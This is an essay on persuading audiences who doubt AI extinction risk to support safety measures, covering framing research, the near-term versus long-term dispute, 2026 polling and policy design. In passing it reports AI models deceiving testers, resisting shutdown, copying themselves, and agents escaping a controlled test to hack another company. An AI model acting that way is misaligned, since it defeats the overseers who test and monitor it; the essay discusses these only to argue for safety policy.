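# How to argue for AI safety to people who do not believe AI could end humanity

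## The two cases for AI safety and why people choose between them

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its supporters want companies and governments to take steps such as testing new AI models before releasing them. Most of those steps depend on persuading other people, such as a legislator who could require the test or an engineer who would have to run it. Supporters can argue from harm that AI does now or will probably do within a few years. They can also argue that far more capable AI could one day kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many supporters believe both arguments, but much of their audience believes only the first or would rather not discuss human extinction at all, so anyone who writes a speech or leaflet has to decide which argument to put first.

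### One practice, two reasons

Suppose a company has trained a new model and, before selling it, gives it to testers who try to make it do damage. They ask it for messages that would trick a pensioner into giving away bank details, or for a way into a hospital's computer network. They may also give it harmless requests and check whether it hides what it is doing, ignores its instructions or tries to stop people from switching it off. If the results are bad enough, the company repairs the model or holds it back.

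This kind of testing is a *safety practice*, something a developer or government does to reduce harm from AI. Other examples are incident reporting and outside audits.

An advocate can give a legislator two reasons to require testing. The first is *near-term harm*, which is harm that AI already causes or could plausibly cause within a few years. Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, for example, and testing shows how much a new model would help them. The second is *loss of control*, which means that developers may build systems that act against their operators' wishes and that nobody can reliably stop. Testing gives developers a chance to notice the signs while they can still do something about them. At its worst, loss of control is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover, but a system could also escape its operators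 and do only limited damage.

A message's *frame* is the aspect of an issue it puts first, and so the reason it gives for caring. An *extinction message* is one whose main reason for AI safety is that AI could kill or disempower humanity.

"Near-term" is a common but awkward label. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. It adds that the word can belittle people who put present harms first by suggesting they are short-sighted. The two cases differ in the kind and size of the harm, and in how much a listener must accept about future technology before the argument works.

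The two reasons also lead to slightly different tests. People worried about fraud would test what a model does for a criminal, while people worried about loss of control would test what it does unprompted, and might also test it before the company uses it in its own offices, because a system could get out of hand before it is on sale. The reason given for a law can therefore affect what it requires. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable. Its text referred to reducing the danger of catastrophe from systems "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, call that framing alarmist and cite critics who think such bills steer American policy towards speculative threats. One could defend much the same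 testing rule without mentioning any model that does not yet exist.

### Different words and different reasons

Researchers use "framing" for two things that are easily confused. One is *equivalence framing*, which presents the same facts in different words. The standard example is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked one group of participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described by deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per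 cent of this group chose the certain option.

*Emphasis framing* changes the reason a speaker gives. Someone who defends a hate group's right to march can talk about free speech, and an opponent can talk about public order. Both may be accurate, but each asks the listener to weigh a consideration that the other doesn't emphasize.

Messages about AI safety nearly always use emphasis framing. An advocate who talks about fraud instead of extinction is making a different claim about the world, and a person can believe either claim without the other. It is also possible to frame a message by rewording the same fact, for example by reporting that a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests or that it complied with 3.

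This affects how to read the experiments that compare such messages. Someone whose choice flips in Tversky and Kahneman's problem has been inconsistent, but someone who supports testing after hearing about fraud and is unmoved after hearing about extinction may be consistent, because they think fraud is common and extinction far-fetched. The messages also differ in how bad the harm is, how soon it comes, how likely it sounds and how frightening it is. When one message does better than another, we can't tell from the comparison alone which of those differences was responsible.

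### The dispute up to 2023

People were arguing over which reason should come first before ChatGPT existed. In 2016 the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination in policing and hiring. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

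Both remarks appear in Seth Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which tries to make peace between two camps, presentists and futurists, by explaining each camp's reasoning. Baum thought many futurists start from ethics. If all lives count equally, then future lives count too, there could be vastly more of them, and AI matters because it might determine whether they exist. Most presentists start from the technology. They want to work on systems that exist and regard claims about distant ones as untestable, and some fear for the field's respectability after earlier cycles of hype and disappointment. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people angry about racial bias in sentencing also leads some futurists to neglect that bias.

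Baum proposed looking for work that serves both camps, such as professional norms under which AI researchers care what their systems do to society, technical research that applies to weak and strong systems alike, and policies that bring AI expertise into government. He also thought it would often help to emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. He expected some people who start by caring about present effects to reflect on the ethics and come to care about distant ones, and he added that what is now long-term AI may one day be near-term. He supported this expectation with an analogy to norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted. It is a reasonable guess, but he offered no data on whether people who adopt one concern go on to adopt the other.

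A year later Stephen Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see a gulf between the two camps. They argued that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens much later, and that researchers on present harms could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Others later proposed that the camps agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them, an idea that *Bridging the gap* borrows from legal theory.

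Any truce between the two sides ended in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study the industry's existing harms objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented it as the work of a historic coalition. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the press release the center's director, Dan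 Hendrycks, also mentioned malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, but extinction was the only AI risk named in the statement itself.

In June the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It described stories about existential risk as fearmongering, and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, listing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software as the real threat. Part of their case rested on the claim that language models cannot reason, which looks much weaker now, but the harms they listed do not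 depend on it.

These complaints rest on the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues spelled out the reasoning in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They argue that calling extinction a global priority must therefore take attention and resources from problems such as surveillance, privacy or the effect of AI on workers. Researchers later tested this claim about attention.

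Richards and colleagues also compared the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a bad enough outcome, however unlikely, outweighs every other concern. They argued that rogue superintelligence is very unlikely because AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials, and because people would have many chances to step in before the economy became fully automated.

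In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied to *Nature* by appealing to ordinary risk management. The worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm. Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about rubber seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the figure nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger everyone, Price suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit, which is about one serious accident per ten million flights. On Pascal, Price agreed that absurdly small probabilities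 cause trouble for any such rule, but the probabilities that experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny.

Much of this depends on the odds of losing control of AI. If they are one in ten, Price is right and *Nature* was reckless, but if they are one in a billion, the comparison with Pascal holds up well. Bristow and colleagues similarly say that how much credence people give to out-of-control AI is arguably one of the root differences between the camps. They also find that the camps differ in values, with one side mostly wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, and the other wanting to help those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

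Price's rule shows that a modest probability of extinction deserves serious work, but someone can accept every step of his argument and still write a leaflet that opens with fraud rather than extinction. Many people worry about both present harms and extinction. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) argues that such risks are no reason to keep quiet about present harms. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms and takes long-term ones seriously, and in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it objects mainly to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets.

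### The comparison with religion

Critics have compared extinction arguments to several religious ideas, including Pascal's wager. A common complaint is that these arguments are *eschatological beliefs* (religious or secular beliefs about how the world or human history ends) expressed in technical language.

The scholarly version began as a description of optimists. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people download their minds into machines and become immortal. Geraci was writing about people such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to this.

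*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot fits their warnings into a six-stage story that runs from a corrupt present through prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger and rescue to utopia. Mass unemployment is the tribulation, a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist, and the few researchers who can make AI safe are the saviours. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

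The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political argument. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to free people from the limits of body and lifespan, and longtermists treat the far future as a moral priority. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page introducing the paper on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents these ideas as an explanation of why companies are trying to build human-level AI. Torres, who left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that too, described the bundle as a "secular religion" in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). It offers immortality, paradise and even resurrection, through the freezing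 of bodies. On this view, the people who fear AI and the people who want to accelerate it belong to the same group of movements but disagree about humanity's ultimate fate, in a "clash of eschatologies". Some critics conclude that warnings from people in these movements have no moral or intellectual standing.

Torres, the person best known for calling these beliefs a religion, also expects human extinction if the believers get their way. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and they have supported a moratorium on AI research.

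The basic reply is that an argument's resemblance to religion does not show that the argument is false. Where a belief came from, or what it sounds like, is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Thelot's secular example of the rescue stage is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and Richards and colleagues, who are critical of extinction talk, list a large strike as a known existential risk. If the template fits a real danger as well as an invented one, we cannot use it to tell which kind AI is.

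A more careful version of the objection appeals to track records. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of which have passed or will presumably pass without incident, so there seems little reason to expect this prophecy to do better. The objection has some force, because people do hear many persuasive arguments that turn out to be wrong. A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that distrusting complicated arguments is often sensible, though taken too far it would stop anyone from relying on their own reasoning. But the list could never have included a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Most of its entries also rest on scripture or revelation, whereas claims about AI systems imply some predictions that people can check along the way, such as whether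 models deceive their testers.

James Hughes suggested a better use for the comparison in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008). Movements that await the end of the world tend to overestimate or underestimate the danger and to become fatalistic about it. A person can check their own reasoning for these habits and keep whatever is well grounded. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of research from the University of British Columbia, reports that people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support measures against global threats. Those who campaign against human extinction from AI mostly don't share this fatalism, since they think people can prevent it and demand laws to that end.

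The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL argument is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community that the acronym covers, grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label picks out real shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future. But people can accept the argument about AI risk without wanting to live forever or settle the stars. Brennan thinks the disagreement with Torres is about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity in 30 years.

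That seems logically right, but advocates still have a practical problem, because listeners make the comparison whether or not it is fair. In 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about existential risk sound closer to religion than to research. In April 2026, after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", although AI safety supporters had overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Advocates have to find out how many people in each audience, whether legislators, engineers or voters, hear extinction arguments that way.

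## Finding out what an audience already believes

An advocate who says that an audience "doesn't believe in existential risk" could mean at least four things. Some people think AI could not possibly end humanity. Some think it could but almost certainly won't. Many accept that it may well happen but care more about immediate concerns such as paying the rent, and some refuse to discuss it, whatever they privately think. An argument that persuades one of these groups can be useless with another, so it helps to find out which of these views the audience holds before writing anything.

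### Four ways of not believing

People can only tell a pollster that extinction is impossible if the pollster offers that answer. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely AI was to end the human race, and 10 per cent said it was impossible. A vaguer question can miss this group. In September 2026 YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably give the same answer as a person who puts it at zero. Expert estimates of the odds probably won't persuade someone who thinks extinction is impossible, because that person may have a fixed view about what machines are, such as that software only does what its programmers tell it to do. An advocate can discuss that view, or ask for something that makes sense even if the view is right.

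A researcher has to ask about likelihood and severity separately to find people who think extinction possible but improbable. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and severity of 18 risks, ranging from privacy and bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. Someone who thinks this way may still want precautions, and Price's comparison with the accident rate of airlines suits them well. Asking for a number helps, since "unlikely" could mean one in twenty or one in a billion.

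Other people accept the danger but rank it low. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or vote on, as distinct from what they say when a pollster raises it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. Voters who expected extinction but did not rank AI as an important issue made up 25 per cent of the sample, which leaves only about 2 per cent who expected extinction and ranked AI high. The other 4 per cent or so ranked AI high without expecting extinction, so most of the voters who cared most about AI seem to have had some other reason.

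More evidence of danger won't do much to move that 25 per cent, because they already say they accept it. Jain and a colleague think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, after which opinion could move fast. Some of these voters may also hold the belief only weakly. Saying "likely" to a pollster commits them to nothing, and a person who really expected everyone to die would presumably rank that above the price of petrol. Either way, an advocate has to give them a reason to act this year.

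Polls are worst at finding people who refuse to engage with the subject, since someone who thinks the question is silly can skip the survey or tick any box. The Pulse survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, included a statement that might have appealed to them. It polled about 5,600 American adults from February to April 2025. Some respondents rated a statement of concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and others rated a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, the first version averaged 1.4 and the second 1.0. A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed with the second version also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, so agreeing with it doesn't reliably identify people who refuse to engage. The public doesn't clearly divide into the two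 camps from the earlier dispute among researchers, and most people seem to worry about both kinds of harm or neither.

Suspicion of the speaker is easier to measure. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports on a September 2026 poll for Politico. About half of American adults said AI executives sincerely believe their warnings about the end of humanity, and 26 per cent called the warnings a marketing strategy. A listener who thinks the warnings are marketing has no reason to consider how likely the risk is. Others avoid the topic for professional reasons. A legislator may take the risk seriously but never want to mention it at a hearing, and is likely to admit this only in a private conversation.

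### The September 2026 warnings and the polls that followed

That September the extinction argument reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

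Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had already given similar estimates, Hinton 10 to 20 per cent and Musk as much as 20. According to Axios, this story drew so much attention because a senior researcher still at the company agreed with the one who had quit. Inside a lab, "10 per cent" can mean that people are very uncertain about a new technology, but outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Many people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, or fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

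Pollsters began asking about AI at once. Blaze Media's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll published on 18 September, in which most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and want to slow development without stopping it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covers an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential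 Threat to Humanity*. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released in October.

The headline numbers from these polls differ widely. The table shows three of the polls alongside The Argument's poll and one that YouGov ran in early 2026.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
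| AP-NORC, October | It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | about 80% |
| Quinnipiac, September | They are very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (17%), or there is a significant (20%) or moderate (26%) risk that it will | 63% |
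| YouGov, early 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The results probably differ mostly because the polls asked people to agree with different things. Almost anyone can want AI kept under control, including someone who thinks it already is. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be somewhat concerned that something *could potentially threaten* survival, while The Argument's had to call extinction likely. Politico summarised its own result as 63 per cent of Americans saying AI "could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes. That summary is fair, but the largest group within the 63 per cent chose "moderate", an answer that also attracts people who haven't made up their minds.

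When people say how "concerned" they are, their answer mixes how likely a thing seems with how bad it would be. A mother can be very concerned about kidnapping and know that it is extremely rare. In the 2023 poll that offered "impossible" as an answer, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 25 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. AI came fifth, at 46 per cent, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, yet 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers seem logically inconsistent, and naming a cause seems to raise the number of people who say they are concerned.

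Question order mattered less than one might fear, at least in that case. YouGov had already asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, right after questions about machines overtaking human intelligence and the letter calling for a pause. Critics complained that those questions primed people to worry. The poll of nine causes left out those questions and let people say "impossible" first, and 46 per cent were still concerned.

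Some people who worry about survival are more worried about human misuse of AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. An advocate who quotes the 73 per cent to a legislator as the share of voters who fear rogue AI is overstating it. Quoting the poll question with the figure avoids this.

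Opinion outside the United States looks similar. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Canada and the US. According to a Ukrainian-language report, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12 per cent thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17 per cent in the US. Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country wanted a pause in developing more advanced systems.

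### Whether the warnings changed opinion

A few pollsters had asked the same or nearly the same question before September, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*); in late September, 53 per cent did. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but a change that small could easily be chance. At the start of June, 65 per cent told Economist/YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), and in October, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast.

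So the most widely read extinction warning to date did not visibly turn the public against AI, though many people were hostile already. It may still have had effects that these questions missed. Someone who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone by 2036 need not change their answer about whether it harms their daily life. Opposite shifts among different groups can also cancel out in a total. And none of the questions asked people to rank AI against inflation or health care, so they don't show whether the share who put it in their top two, 6 per cent in June, had grown. My guess is that a shock like this would affect that share most.

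Even if the numbers had jumped, it would be hard to credit the rise to Coxon and Hubinger. The heads of the big AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same month, and 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed that news. OpenAI had also disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Such a jump did happen in Britain in 2023, and its cause was also hard to identify. In 2016, only 5 per cent of Britons named AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023) describes a sudden rise in that share after the extinction statement of that year, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those same months.

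The clearest change is that the American left now worries more about AI than the right does. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by BusinessWorld found that 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 61 per cent in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while concern among conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44. A gap had opened before Coxon resigned. In early 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Advice from 2023 that treats AI risk as a nonpartisan subject is out of date, at least in the US.

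### The reasons people gave in 2023

Polls with fixed answers don't reveal why someone disagrees. In 2023, soon after the extinction statement came out, the Pulse survey showed it to a new sample of Americans, asked whether they agreed, and had them explain why in their own words. About 31 per cent disagreed. The researchers sorted these people's explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

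The most common theme, in 36 per cent of the explanations, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up often. Another 23 per cent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said AI was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent said people would always control AI, and as many pointed to its benefits. Five per cent said AI could not do harm, typically because it has no feelings or awareness. Only 3 per cent mentioned science fiction.

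That last figure shows that very few ordinary sceptics made the comparison with religion and fantasy that critics like to make, although people may think a warning sounds like a film plot and write down a more respectable reason. Evangelical belief did not seem to make people dismissive either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 32 per cent of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, against 24 per cent of other Christians.

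"Other priorities" was a prominent objection partly because the statement put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison without necessarily objecting to work on AI safety. Younger people raised other priorities much more often than older people (43 per cent against 28), which fits with how many of them had climate change in mind. The researchers found this age difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger sample to confirm it. People are also not very good at knowing why they believe things. If an advocate answers an objection and the listener immediately raises another, the first may not have been the real reason.

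"Not yet" has probably held up worst of these replies. Many people who gave it seemed to think that if AI could not cause extinction in 2023, nobody needed to worry about it in 2023. That argument always relied on the unstated assumption that people would notice the danger in time and be able to act. The reply is also harder to defend now, because AI agents have broken into companies during tests.

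### Questions to ask before writing the speech

Guessing from appearances works badly. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, found that demographics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. It found no significant effect of politics on overall concern. YouGov did find a political difference, but it asked specifically about extinction. Even on YouGov's figures, an advocate who assumed that every liberal worries about extinction and no conservative does would be wrong about roughly four people in ten.

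Five questions will do for most audiences, in this order:

1. Which two or three public issues matter most to you at the moment?
2. What, if anything, worries you about AI?
3. How likely is it that AI will one day cause human extinction: impossible, less than 1 in 1,000, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, or more than that?
4. When people warn that AI could end humanity, why do you think they do it?
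5. Would you support requiring independent safety tests for the most powerful AI systems, even if that slowed them down?

The first question comes before any mention of AI because mentioning AI would bias the answer. The fourth lets people who refuse to discuss the subject explain why. The fifth checks whether the disagreement matters for the request, and often it won't. Quinnipiac found that 25 per cent of Americans were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only 14 per cent did not support requiring companies to meet independent safety standards. So at least 11 per cent were unconcerned about survival but supported the standards.

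In an invented example, an advocate is going to speak to forty hospital managers and sends them the questions a week ahead, promising anonymity. Nearly all name staffing or budgets as their top issue, and nobody names AI. When asked about AI, most mention stolen patient records and cyberattacks. Five call extinction impossible, twenty-two put the chance below 1 in 1,000, nine put it higher, and four leave the question blank and write that the whole thing is hype to sell software. Thirty-three say they would support the tests.

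Opening the talk with extinction would mean arguing with twenty-seven people about something most of them don't need to believe to agree with the request. It would also do little for the nine, who already take the risk seriously and still listed staffing first. The advocate would do better to begin by describing an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, ask for the tests, and answer candidly if one of the nine brings up extinction. The advocate should also find out whether the four who wrote about hype distrust the claim or the companies making it, since someone who distrusts AI companies may be keen to have outsiders test their products.

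## Choosing a request that does not depend on belief in extinction

Most of the invented hospital managers supported safety tests, although only a few took the risk of extinction seriously. They agreed on a rule but disagreed about one of the main reasons for it, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Much ordinary law depends on such agreements.

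### Agreeing on the rule without the reason

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of people who vote for the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. One believes people have duties to nature, another that the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third that some obscure plant might contain a medicine. People can also accept a 60 mph speed limit without much of a theory of criminal punishment.

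Sunstein was mostly interested in judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues who disagree with them. He also thought it respectful to leave other people's deepest commitments alone when a case can be decided without them. He wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when judges get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Similarly, if a legislator balks at "existential risk", an advocate usually does better to ask about a specific test for a specific kind of model than to appeal to a broader principle.

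People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein points out that everyone knows murder is wrong, yet people disagree about abortion. Congress could often create regulatory agencies only because legislators agreed on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety" and left others to decide what they meant. A law telling AI companies to take "reasonable" precautions would postpone the argument about extinction until an official had to decide what was reasonable against a danger that half the legislators considered imaginary.

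Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap*. They thought it suited questions that nobody is likely to settle soon but that need action now. One of their examples is AI-generated disinformation, which damages elections now and could later leave a society too confused to respond to a larger danger. Another is military AI, where campaigners with near-term and long-term worries had already worked together for years. They also expected policies that both camps accept to last longer, because these don't assume that AI will advance and needn't become obsolete if it does.

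The paper's historical evidence is thinner. It cites the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. It contrasts them with nanotechnology researchers, whose political influence may have been reduced by a public quarrel in 2003. These are a few hand-picked cases, and the missile scientists presumably agreed about why nuclear war was bad. The cases are better evidence that a united front helps than that people can maintain one without shared reasons.

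Stix and Maas also name three weaknesses of such an agreement. It can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. It can also be too vague to achieve anything. Their example of an empty agreement is "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which they contrast with a certification scheme that specifies its tests. An advocate therefore needs to make a precise request and know in advance where the two reasons for it would stop supporting the same policy.

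### Five practices and where the reasons diverge

The table gives both reasons for five common requests. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and can usually remove its safeguards.

| Practice | Reason from present harm | Reason from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shows whether a model helps with fraud or encourages a depressed user to self-harm | Shows whether a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown while the developer can still hold it back |
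| Incident reporting | Lets officials count injuries and trace their causes | Warns of behaviour that would be dangerous in a stronger model |
| Outside audits | Stop companies from being the only judges of their own products | Check claims about models that nobody outside the company has used |
| Security of model weights | Keeps models away from criminals and hostile states | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, or for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
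| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Gives developers a financial reason to prevent a disaster |

The two reasons for testing call for different tests and apply to different models. A small, cheap chatbot can harm a teenager, so a rule about present harm has to be based on who uses a product and for what. Systems that escape control will probably be among the most capable, so a rule about that danger can start with models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. The first rule would cover every companion app but might miss an unreleased research model, while the second would cover the research model but might miss the apps.

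How much near misses matter depends on why incidents are reported. An incident in which nobody gets hurt can wait if the aim is to reduce injuries, but it may be the most important kind to report if the aim is to learn whether developers are losing control, since the first serious failure might also be the last. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, mostly follows the first aim. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody would normally fall outside those two categories. The law makes one exception that serves the second aim. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if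 the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An auditor concerned with present harm can learn a lot by buying the product and testing it. An auditor judging the risk of losing control of AI needs access to unreleased models and the company's own monitoring, which companies will resist much harder. The two concerns also affect how soon audits need to start. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The delay is sensible if harm builds up slowly, but for someone who shares Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction within a decade, it uses up a large part of the time available.

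Nearly everyone agrees that companies should protect their model weights from theft, but people agree much less about whether companies should release weights openly. Open release lets universities study a model and small firms build on it, and some people who worry about the power of big technology companies favour it for that reason. Someone who fears loss of control may want to forbid it for the strongest models, because nobody can recall weights after publication. SB 53 avoids this dispute by requiring the biggest developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights. The requirement covers "internal or external parties", so a company has to consider its own staff as well as hackers.

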